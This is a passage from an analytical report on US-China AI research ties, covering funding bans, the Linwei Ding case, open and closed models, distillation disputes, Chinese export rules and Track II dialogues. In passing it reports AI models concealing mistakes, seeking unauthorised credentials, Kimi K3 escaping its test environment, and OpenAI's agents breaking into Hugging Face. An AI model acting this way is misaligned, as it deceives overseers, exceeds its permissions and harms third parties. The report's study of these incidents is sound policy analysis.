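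On 23 July the department also updated its list of universities and institutes it accuses of problematic activities. The list has 130 names, 88 of them Chinese, and now includes Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026). Neither is mainly a military university. China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of politicising research and promised unspecified measures to protect Chinese institutions.

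The NSF announced a similar policy on 8 July. Quaggin's *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (2026) describes it as a move from case-by-case approval to a ban. The policy also bars senior researchers on an NSF project from holding a post at a listed organisation or taking research money from one. According to Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026), the agency intended to start the policy in the fiscal year that began in October, but gave no exact date and did not define "research collaboration".

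Reports differ on how much of Chinese science this covers. SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* excerpts a *Science* article that said the ban would reach nearly all Chinese research institutions. AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026) mentions many Chinese companies but only some Chinese universities. Both descriptions could be fair, because most of China's roughly 3,000 colleges and universities do little research. The lists could omit the great majority of them and still cover most of the institutions where American scientists would look for partners.

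Other agencies have acted less openly. NIH officials have asked some grant holders to remove papers with foreign co-authors from their progress reports, according to a *Science* report excerpted in SEJ's *US Researchers Face New Limits On Publishing With Foreign Collaborators*. NIH published no formal guidance, so scientists elsewhere had to guess whether they would be asked too. NASA has told some grant holders that they may have broken a law against using NASA funds for bilateral projects with China, and R&D World reports that the agency raised the possibility of lawsuits.

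Republicans in Congress want to make the new bans permanent. The U.S. Senate's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), which Senator Jim Banks introduced in May, would extend them to every federal agency. It counts co-authorship, data sharing and joint supervision of students as collaboration when they are part of a federally funded project. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, proposed it as an amendment to the next defence bill, according to NAICU's *Washington Update*. The defence bill was still unfinished in mid-November, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls its future uncertain because Democrats will control both chambers from January.

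The White House budget office has proposed a rule for all federal grants that could go further. It would ban work with countries under national security restrictions, which a former State Department official told McKenzie might include even some American allies. The proposal drew nearly 500,000 public comments. China Daily reports that the Washington Post analysed 50,000 of them and found at least 88 per cent opposed.

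### The security case

Supporters of these rules base their argument on China's policy of military-civil fusion. An American professor may trust a colleague in Shanghai, but neither can control what the colleague's university does with the results. A 2017 Chinese law also requires organisations and citizens to assist the intelligence services when asked. Supporters therefore argue that a partner's good intentions offer little protection, so the government should judge the partner's institution.

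In *CCP on the Quad* (2024), the House committee on China counted nearly 9,000 papers that had co-authors at Chinese institutions and came from research funded by the Pentagon or American intelligence. More than 2,000 of them had co-authors at institutions in China's defence research and industrial base. In a second report a year later, the committee found about 1,400 more papers from Pentagon-funded work since mid-2023, more than half of which involved organisations with such defence ties. Moolenaar, quoted in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar*, calls it "straightforward" to stop federal money from paying for work with national security risks.

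These figures show that American defence money has supported work with institutions that serve the Chinese military, but not how much the Chinese military gained. A paper often acknowledges several grants, and the Chinese co-author may have done a part that no American paid for. The papers the committee found were also public, so engineers at a Chinese weapons institute could have read them without a joint project.

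Joint work passes on tacit knowledge that published papers do not contain, which worries security officials. Their case for concern is strongest for institutions such as China's National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the armed forces, and weaker for a large civilian university with some military contracts.

A list of institutions also avoids one fault of the China Initiative, because the Pentagon's rules consider where a professor's partner works, not the professor's ethnic background. But Chinese-born professors are more likely to have old classmates at a listed university, so the burden still falls unevenly. Even so, a published list gives researchers fair warning, which Gang Chen did not have.

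### Linwei Ding and Google's files

The best-known recent AI case concerns Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. He came to the United States from China in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019. His work gave him access to the design of the computing systems Google uses to train its large AI models. From May 2022 to May 2023 he copied confidential files to a personal account. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts the number at more than 500, while a later indictment described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* puts it at more than 1,000.

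A Chinese start-up offered Ding the job of chief technology officer soon after he began copying files. In 2023 he founded a company in China, which promised in a document to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. He also applied to a Chinese government talent programme. According to prosecutors, he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China promoting his company, so that he would appear to be in the office.

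In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* presented the case as theft for China's benefit. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions. He found no indication that Ding's Chinese colleagues worked for the Chinese government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

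The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison. The sentence was longer than the guidelines suggested because the judge thought they understated how serious the theft was. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding also has to pay Google nearly $190,000. He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

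Ding's case partly supports the security argument, because he took valuable AI technology and tried to use it in China, whether or not he meant to help the Chinese state. But none of the rules for universities would have stopped him. He had no federal grant and no academic partner in China, and the export rule on foreign nationals stopped applying to him when he became a permanent resident in 2021. Google could have caught him earlier by noticing the uploads. A ban on joint papers with Fudan addresses a different danger from the one in Ding's case.

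### What happened to scientists with Chinese partners

Li and colleagues offer the most detailed estimate of how much the tensions have harmed American scientists. They used Dimensions, a database of about 140 million publications and 7.1 million grants, to find scientists in the United States who had written at least three papers with colleagues in China between 2009 and 2013. They compared this group with scientists whose foreign co-authors all worked in other countries. Matching the two groups on field, career stage, funding, number of papers, citations and other characteristics left 6,926 scientists with co-authors in China and 13,685 without.

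The researchers compared how each group's funding changed after 2018, the year the China Initiative began. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group of interest. It removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a cut in the total budget. They measured funding as a logarithm and obtained a difference of −0.193. Converted to a percentage, that is

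e^(−0.193) − 1 ≈ −0.175,

or 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than scientists in the comparison group received. Funding from all sources fell by 10.8 per cent relative to the comparison group, but that result could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.059). So other funders may have made up part of the loss.

Li and colleagues also counted how many scientists stopped publishing for three years in a row. By the end of 2021, 8 per cent of those with Chinese co-authors had done so, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Scientists of Asian descent made up 56 per cent of those with Chinese co-authors, but 64 per cent of those in that group who stopped publishing. Engineering and computing were among the fields where more scientists stopped. Some of those in computing may have moved to companies where they still do research but are not allowed to publish it.

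Many scientists changed their subject. The researchers measured this by comparing the journals each scientist cited before and after, and found a larger shift among those with Chinese co-authors. Scientists who shifted most lost less funding. But changing subject did not help scientists of Asian descent, people early in their careers, or those in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology. The benefit for everyone else may be smaller than it appears, because scientists who can change subject easily may also be better at winning grants.

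The main difficulty, as with the fall in joint papers, is separating the China Initiative's effect from that of the pandemic, which began about a year later. China's long border closure could have hurt researchers with Chinese partners more than those with French ones. That could explain lost papers, but it is a less convincing explanation for lost American grants. The estimate could also be too small, because some Chinese American scientists without partners in China may have been too frightened to apply for grants, which would have reduced the comparison group's funding too.

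The study does not show whether agencies rejected these scientists or whether the scientists stopped applying. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, provides some evidence that they stopped applying. It reports the survey in which most Chinese-origin scientists said they did not feel safe. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent said they now avoided applying for them. About 61 per cent of all respondents had thought about leaving the country. People with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer, so the true shares could be lower. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, when the China Initiative was ending and fear was probably near its height.

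Ruixue Jia and colleagues found a similar pattern in the life sciences, in *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (2024). They compared scientists who had worked with China to those who had worked with other countries, before and after the NIH investigations began. Those with Chinese partners became less productive, particularly on measures that took citations into account. In interviews, scientists said they were reluctant to start or continue work with colleagues in China.

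Philippe Aghion and colleagues also found harm in China. In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-authors?* (2023), they report that Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans before 2018 moved away from American partners afterwards, and that the average quality of their papers fell. Some backers of the China Initiative wanted to slow Chinese research and might count this as a success. For anyone who hopes scientists can help the two governments cooperate, the breakup of existing partnerships matters more than the fall in quality.

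All four studies cover science at large or the life sciences, and machine learning may differ. Machine learning professors can get money from technology companies, which makes them less dependent on federal grants than most biologists. Li and colleagues' measure of changes in subject also suits the field poorly, because it covers journals but not conferences.

The evidence for machine learning itself is mostly anecdotal. A computer science professor at a leading public university told The Wire China that he publishes all his research but is very careful with Chinese colleagues because he does not want to attract scrutiny. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," he said. He also found it very hard to get applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University, though better jobs in China may explain this as much as fear does.

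### Narrow rules and broad ones

Careful universities tend to go beyond what the rules require. In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties within two weeks, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026). In October it announced more than 80 actions to end relationships. The Pentagon acknowledged in the announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*, that some of these actions were precautionary and involved organisations that were not on the list. It publicly praised seven universities for doing more than it had asked.

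The penalties explain much of this caution. An organisation that wrongly certifies that it follows the NSF policy could be sued under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, even if the error was reckless rather than deliberate. The law firm Steptoe therefore advises universities to take control of grant applications away from individual professors and to examine joint papers, visiting scholars and shared data. A university gains little from one more paper with researchers in Shanghai and could lose a great deal, so its lawyers have good reason to advise against it.

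Rules differ in whether they target a person's past, a project, or a particular subject.

| Rule | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE Research Act | Funding for people who worked with hostile foreign entities in the past five years | Dropped in December 2025 |
| Pentagon rules | Funded projects with organisations on 13 lists | In force |
| NSF policy | Funded projects with listed organisations, and senior staff's posts there | Planned for the fiscal year from October 2026 |
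| Banks's bill | All federally funded work with listed organisations, including co-authorship | Introduced in May 2026 |
| Canadian policy | Grants to advance a sensitive technology, if a team member is affiliated with a listed institution | In force since 2024 |

Canada's policy is narrower than the American bans because it applies only when a project has both a sensitive subject and a tie to a listed institution. A Canadian biologist with a federal grant can work with a listed Chinese university if the project does not advance a technology on the government's list. The policy covers only current ties, so a researcher can give up a Chinese post and then apply. The first list of institutions had about 100 names, most of them Chinese. AI is one of the sensitive technologies, so the policy restricts machine learning more than most fields.

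The Netherlands has relied more on advice. Since 2022 its universities have been able to ask a government contact point about a proposed partner or visitor, and officials from several ministries help to answer. The government also drafted a law to screen individual researchers before they get access to the most sensitive knowledge, and published it for public comment in 2025. Advice lets universities judge projects case by case, but they can ignore it, and a small university may lack the staff to assess a Chinese laboratory even with help.

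American universities would prefer to keep the project-by-project reviews that the Pentagon used until this year. In a letter that McKenzie quotes, their associations argued that such reviews allow work in fields where China is ahead and Americans can learn from it. The associations also warned that agencies were losing many of the staff who handle research security. Those losses partly undermine the case for project-by-project reviews, because careful reviews need experts and checking names against a list does not.

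For AI, a narrow rule could bar joint work on military systems or on making models more capable, while allowing work on testing models for danger. Officials would still have to decide which projects to allow, which would be difficult because some safety methods also improve performance. Under a narrow exception in Banks's bill, an agency head could approve a project that is essential for a clearly defined scientific or national security purpose. The agency would have to name the researchers and explain its decision to Congress within 30 days. A professor who wanted to develop a safety test with Fudan would therefore need an official willing to defend the project in public.

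### Chinese limits on data and contact

Chinese researchers also face restrictions from their own government. A revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, covers documents and data that concern national security and interests, even if they are not state secrets, but does not precisely define what that includes. A few months earlier, CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off many foreign subscribers' access to dissertations, conference papers and official statistics. Staff at public universities generally need their employer's approval for work trips abroad.

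Since 2021 Chinese law has also required a government security assessment before anyone sends "important data" abroad. In March 2024 the government relaxed the rules and exempted data from academic cooperation if it contained no personal information or important data. The change probably helps ordinary machine learning research, where many datasets are already public. It helps less with sensitive data, because a researcher who misjudges what counts as important may have broken a security law.

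The studies of lost funding and fear all covered scientists in the United States, so it is much less clear how far Chinese rules have contributed to the decline in joint work. Some projects would fall under both sets of rules. If an American and a Chinese laboratory wanted to compare how their models respond to questions about making pathogens, they would need to exchange the questions and the answers. The American professor would have to check whether the partner was on a list and whether the answers contained controlled technology, and the Chinese professor would have to check whether the answers counted as important data. Either university could stop the project by taking too long to decide.

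## Open publication, open models and growing secrecy

The new funding rules restrict joint projects but do not stop researchers from reading each other's work. An American professor who may not spend a Pentagon grant on work with an Alibaba engineer can still download Alibaba's models, study them and publish what she finds. She needs no visa and no contact with anyone at Alibaba. Officials find such ties hard to cut, but companies can cut them easily by keeping their best methods and models secret.

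### Papers, code and weights

A paper describes what a laboratory claims to have done, and published code and data let outside researchers check it. Open weights, the numbers a model has learned in training, let them run the finished model, change it and test it for faults on their own computers, but do not reveal how the developer made it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that most leading Chinese companies publish weights but keep their training data and code private.

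Published research has become much easier to check. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. Among experimental papers, the share that both linked to code and used public data rose from 11 per cent in 2014 to 64 per cent in 2024. To estimate how many results an outsider could reproduce, the researchers borrowed success rates from an earlier study. Its team had reproduced 6 of 7 papers that shared code and data (86 per cent) and 5 of 15 that shared only data (33 per cent). In 2024 another 27 per cent of papers used public data without sharing code, so the estimate for that year was

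0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64.

The same calculation gives 28 per cent for 2014. The rise in sharing is well established, but the estimate is uncertain because a sample of seven papers is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 49 to 97 per cent. The researchers also counted code as available if a paper mentioned a link, whether or not the link worked.

Chinese and American researchers also build on each other's models. WIRED found that Meta's Llama models were a key part of 106 papers at NeurIPS 2025 with authors at Chinese institutions, and that Alibaba's Qwen models appeared in 63 papers with authors at American ones. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) rounds the same counts. Some of the 63 may be joint papers in which a Chinese co-author chose Qwen, and using a model can also mean only testing it. Even so, reuse of these two model families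 was about as common as co-authorship between the two countries, which WIRED found in 141 papers.

Companies do the same. The American start-up Cursor, which makes programming tools, revealed in 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Thorbecke, in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*, also cites a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who estimated that among companies that pitch to the firm and use open-source AI, about 80 per cent use Chinese models. The estimate leaves out start-ups that only pay for models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it does not apply to American start-ups as a whole.

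### What a reader still has to ask

Researchers cannot always reproduce a result, even when the original team has shared its work. Coakley and colleagues describe one study in which researchers could run the code from only 48 per cent of 601 computer science papers that had shared it. In another, a researcher rebuilt the methods of 255 papers from scratch and got the reported results for 63 per cent. Some of the failures were probably due to mistakes in the original work. Others occur because a result can depend on the hardware, the software version, the random starting point or a setting that nobody recorded.

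The people who ran the experiment often know which of these details matter, and a visitor can pick up this tacit knowledge in conversation. A reader has to find it by trial and error, which is inexpensive with a small model but extremely expensive with one that takes weeks to train on thousands of chips. AI agents that write and run code may narrow the gap between readers and visitors because they can try many settings, but they still need the chips.

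Papers also contain little about failed approaches. A team that spends six months on an approach that never works seldom has anything to publish, so another team may repeat the work. This can be dangerous in safety research, because a safeguard that failed in one laboratory may look promising to another.

A model's weights show how it behaves, but not whether its developer would have delayed the launch over a bad test result, or how close it came to doing so. That missing information matters even more to a government. An official who wants to know whether a rival company takes its own warnings seriously will learn more from one frank engineer than from the model.

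Companies have begun to publish some of their failures. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September 2026, such as models concealing mistakes or seeking credentials they were not authorised to have. But these reports are voluntary, and readers in China cannot tell what OpenAI left out.

### What American laboratories keep back

In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) says that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved to be published. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now, which introduced the design behind almost all current language models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked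 some work entirely, including papers with sensitive details of its Gemini models.

Thorbecke estimates that open models are about six months behind the best closed ones, so by the time an embargo on publishing a method ends, a competitor may have found the method or a better one.

Companies are also withholding whole models. By April 2026 Anthropic had given its Mythos model only to a small group of partners, because the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair the flaws first. iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, relaying Bloomberg, gives Anthropic's shortage of computing power as another possible motive. In June the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. According to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told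 staff that the government would approve customers one at a time.

Axios reported that by November OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far ahead of anything they sold, according to Головне в Україні's *В OpenAI та Anthropic побоюються*. A Chinese scientist who learns the companies' public work well, by reading everything they publish and testing every public model, will therefore still know hardly anything about their best work.

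Despite growing secrecy, some companies have disclosed information about their progress, though they seem more willing to reveal how fast they are moving than how they do it. Anthropic announced in September that its Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's research and development, meaning that they carried a task from a general request to a finished result while a person mainly reviewed it. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures on the company's progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

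### Measuring the change

The evidence from counts of company papers is mixed. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of experimental conference papers with a company author has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), whose data end in 2022, found a drop in industry-funded papers at top conferences after 2020. It suggested that companies were turning to quicker outlets such as preprints.

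The share of AI preprints written only by company researchers did not rise as expected between 2021 and 2024. In the sample that *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) examined, it was 5.8 per cent in both years (729 of 12,520 preprints in 2021 and 1,902 of 33,061 in 2024). The share that companies wrote with universities barely changed either, though around 30 per cent of the preprints in each year had no identifiable affiliation.

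Companies publish more papers than they used to, but the rest of the field has grown at least as fast. These counts would miss the most important kind of secrecy, because a company can publish many minor papers while withholding its most important work. Coakley and colleagues found that since 2018 company papers have documented their experiments better than university papers. They suggest that companies may now submit mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage, which would explain why they are so willing to share the code.

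Disclosure scores better measure how much companies reveal of what a rival would want to know. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 items, such as where they got their training data and how much computing power they used. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The researchers rewrote many items for 2025 and added new companies, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5.

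Firmer evidence comes from companies that stopped disclosing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its main model in 2024 but not in 2025. News' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index similarly found that the most advanced models are now the least transparent.

Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged only 30 on the index.

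### Barred users and copied answers

Access to American models also depends on where users are and who owns their company. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms based in China. The Singapore office of a Chinese company is therefore not allowed to use Claude, even though Singapore is an approved market. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) describes code that Anthropic used to detect users with links to China. Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July 2026.

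These restrictions make the exchange uneven. A safety researcher at Berkeley can examine Qwen's inner workings, while one at Tsinghua who wants to know whether Claude will help with a dangerous request may have to rely on what Anthropic and its chosen testers publish.

Much of the companies' caution comes from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but the dispute is over distilling a competitor's. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and American officials accused the company of having distilled leading American models and threatened investigations and sanctions. In China's first official reply, translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the ministry denied the charge and argued that distillation is common in both countries.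 On 8 September three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, and China rejected that too, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026).

Outsiders will struggle to tell whether a model was distilled from Claude, because one that writes like Claude may have learned from Claude directly or from the many web pages that now contain Claude's answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share few secrets, but iPress reports that they have started telling one another how they detect and stop distillation.

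The dispute also makes safety testing harder. To map a model's weaknesses, a researcher may need to send it many thousands of questions and record the answers, which looks to the company much like an attempt to copy the model. If the researcher is in Shanghai, the company has little reason to assume the purpose is safety testing.

### How far China has closed its models

Chinese companies began keeping some of their models closed in spring 2026, including Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni and Z.ai's GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes this to a need for revenue, since Chinese developers have far less investor money than American ones. But DeepSeek released its V4 model openly in April, and Z.ai opened its GLM-5.3 in August. In the autumn, Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights, while Tencent and Moonshot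 reduced their new models' ability to carry out cyberattacks before release, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. These look more like separate business and security decisions than a general retreat from openness.

Beijing has sent mixed signals. While the Commerce Ministry was asking companies about limits on foreign access, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July that countries should encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

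A draft rule followed on 16 October. It would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology of any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached the training threshold and that only four, including Kimi K3, had reached the parameter threshold. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) explain how the draft would treat different ways of sharing such a model.

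| Way of sharing a covered model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Papers and weights that are already public | Exempt |
| New open-source releases | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Joint research that uses resources abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Foreign customers using an app or online service | Not covered |
| Running the model on servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic if the Chinese provider owns the servers |

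Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, but companies already have to register before they export anything it covers. According to an account linked to state television, quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and obtained the right to release and license their models abroad.

The draft would therefore let open releases continue with official permission. It may speed up some releases in the short term, because a company that publishes its weights before the rule is final does not need a licence. The longer-term risk for foreign users is that officials can stop granting automatic licences at any time. Officials cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, as Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out, so any future limit would have to apply to new models.

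### Whether openness calms a rival

People who favour openness argue that secrecy leads to exaggerated fears. A government that can test its rival's models doesn't have to guess what they can do. Open models also let outsiders find problems that a developer might play down. When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, the model broke out of its test environment, although it did not try to attack other companies' websites.

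But accurate information is reassuring only when the truth is better than people feared. When DeepSeek released its open R1 model, Americans learned that China was closer behind than many had assumed, and Thorbecke describes the consternation in Washington at how well cheap Chinese models now compete. Inspecting a rival's public models also reveals little about its unreleased ones, where the most worrying capabilities are likely to appear first.

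The argument is stronger for shared concepts. China's threshold for a very large model, 10²⁶ operations, is the same as the one in Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and California later put that number in its own safety law. China's Commerce Ministry said it had consulted international practice when drafting the rule, and officials could have found the threshold in public documents without meeting any Americans. But Beijing is using it to control exports, not to restrain its own companies, so the shared definition has not yet led the two governments to adopt the same policy.

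Chinese companies have also begun to withhold or weaken their models' dangerous cyber abilities, a little like American ones. Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who used to work at OpenAI, warned in Hong Kong in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a threshold where they could do real harm. American laboratories organise their safety policies around such thresholds. Yao may have brought the idea from OpenAI, but he could equally have read it online. Ding and Anderson, meanwhile, link the companies' changes to signals from the Chinese government.

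The obvious drawback of openness is that it spreads capability along with knowledge. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. A published training method helps every competitor, including those with weaker safeguards.

Whether openness also speeds up the race depends on what a leading company would do with a secure lead. If it would use the extra time for safety, publishing its methods loses time that everyone needs. If it would press on regardless, secrecy does not improve safety and leaves the rival to assume the worst. Pachocki's November essay tried to avoid this choice by pairing OpenAI's figures with a call for common limits on the industry, which Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) quotes Altman as endorsing. Competitors can measure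 a limit against the figures, but they can also use them to see how far they have to go to catch up, and nobody outside OpenAI can easily check them.

### Safety findings and capability methods

A natural compromise is to publish what makes AI safer and withhold what makes it more powerful. A report that a model deceived its testers, or a clear definition of a dangerous capability, is useful to share and gives a competitor little help in building a better model. Training methods are harder to sort because some, such as training on human ratings, make models both safer and more powerful.

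Research on attacks is even harder to publish safely. A paper that explains how to get around a model's safeguards warns the developer, but it also shows other people how to do it. With a closed model, the researcher can tell the company first and publish after it has fixed the problem, much as Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos. That does not work for open weights, because copies already on other people's computers stay vulnerable. Publishing an attack on an open-weight Qwen model may therefore never be entirely safe, even if the same finding about Claude could be safely published after three months.

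Safety tests can also lose their value once they are public. Developers collect training data from the internet, so published test questions may end up in the next model's training data, and the model may then pass because it was trained on the answers. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. American and Chinese laboratories could avoid this problem by publishing how a test works while keeping the questions private, but they would then have to trust each other's results or find a third party to run the test.

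Governments restrict some tools that safety researchers would want to share. Beijing's draft would ban exports of certain systems that verify whether media are authentic, and require a licence for the most accurate detectors of AI-made fakes. Most people would consider both to be safety tools. Officials may worry that a good detector could help someone learn to make fakes that fool it. The exemption for published research helps, since a detector described in a paper could still be shared abroad.

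Commercial interest blurs the distinction further. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that Google DeepMind held back research that showed its own models performing worse than competitors', as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The work on weaknesses is close to a pure safety finding, and the company had no obvious security reason to suppress it.

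The same problem affects outside testers. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI want some control over what independent evaluators publish, because information about a model's risks often overlaps with trade secrets. Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators, though it says they choose their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face and removed private data, but the researchers said their main findings remained. More than 200 scientists have signed a letter asking for fully independent evaluations. The issue particularly affects Chinese readers, who are barred from testing many of these models and must decide how far to believe a report that the developer has edited.

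## From researchers' dialogues to talks between governments on AI

A government can try to learn more about a rival's AI than companies publish by letting people from the two countries talk. Several groups of researchers and former officials have held Track II dialogues on AI, some for years, and in 2026 the American and Chinese governments began new formal talks. These dialogues and talks make it possible to examine the last two links of the chain, which are whether researchers reached decision-makers and whether governments then acted differently as a result.

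### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

In October 2023 four scientists convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua had both won the Turing Award. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, had co-written the standard textbook on AI, and Ya-Qin Zhang had headed Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. A nonprofit called the Safe AI Forum organises the dialogues.

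The public statements list who signed but don't show who first approached whom. The older ties are easy to see, though. Yao taught at American universities for almost three decades before he moved to Tsinghua in 2004. Another veteran of Zhang's old laboratory founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which hosted the second meeting. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang also wrote a paper together on the extreme risks of AI, which was first posted in the same month as the Ditchley meeting and later published in *Science*. IDAIS is therefore a fairly clear case of a dialogue that grew out of existing ties among researchers.

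At Ditchley the participants asked governments to require registration of the most capable models, and asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In March 2024 they met in Beijing, where Geoffrey Hinton also signed the statement. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, single out this statement for its "red lines", which are things no AI system should do. There were five:

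- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help someone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
- persistently mislead its developers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things

Contact between scientists should produce shared technical concepts like these, but they would be more useful if both sides could measure them. The statement does not define how much help with a weapon is "substantial" or how large a loss is serious. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, an American and a Chinese signatory could have disagreed in good faith about whether the agents had crossed the fourth line.

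The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, dealt more with institutions. Participants proposed that national safety authorities agree in advance on how to report incidents and handle emergencies. They also called for research on ways to verify what developers and states say about their AI. Hinton travelled to China for the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025. The signatories asked governments to set red lines that others could verify, and developers to show that a system was safe before deploying it.

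Many of the signatories are senior enough that an official might speak with them. However, the organisers invite people who already take extreme risks seriously, and many machine learning researchers in both countries do not. A joint statement shows that some eminent Chinese and American scientists agree, but it is poor evidence of what their colleagues think. Officials who prefer different advice can get it from other eminent scientists.

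### Former officials and a shared vocabulary

The longest-running dialogue has weaker ties to machine learning research. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held a Track II dialogue on AI since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Its first leaders were John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Brookings and Tsinghua had run a joint policy centre in Beijing since 2006. The dialogue relied on that institutional tie and the two leaders' contacts in government, whereas IDAIS relied on ties formed in laboratories and during doctorates.

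The thirteenth round took place in Dubai on 15 and 16 November 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) reports that more than 30 people took part, including Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defence. They discussed a scheme for sorting AI risks into tiers, worked through specific scenarios, and compared what each side means by "loss of control".

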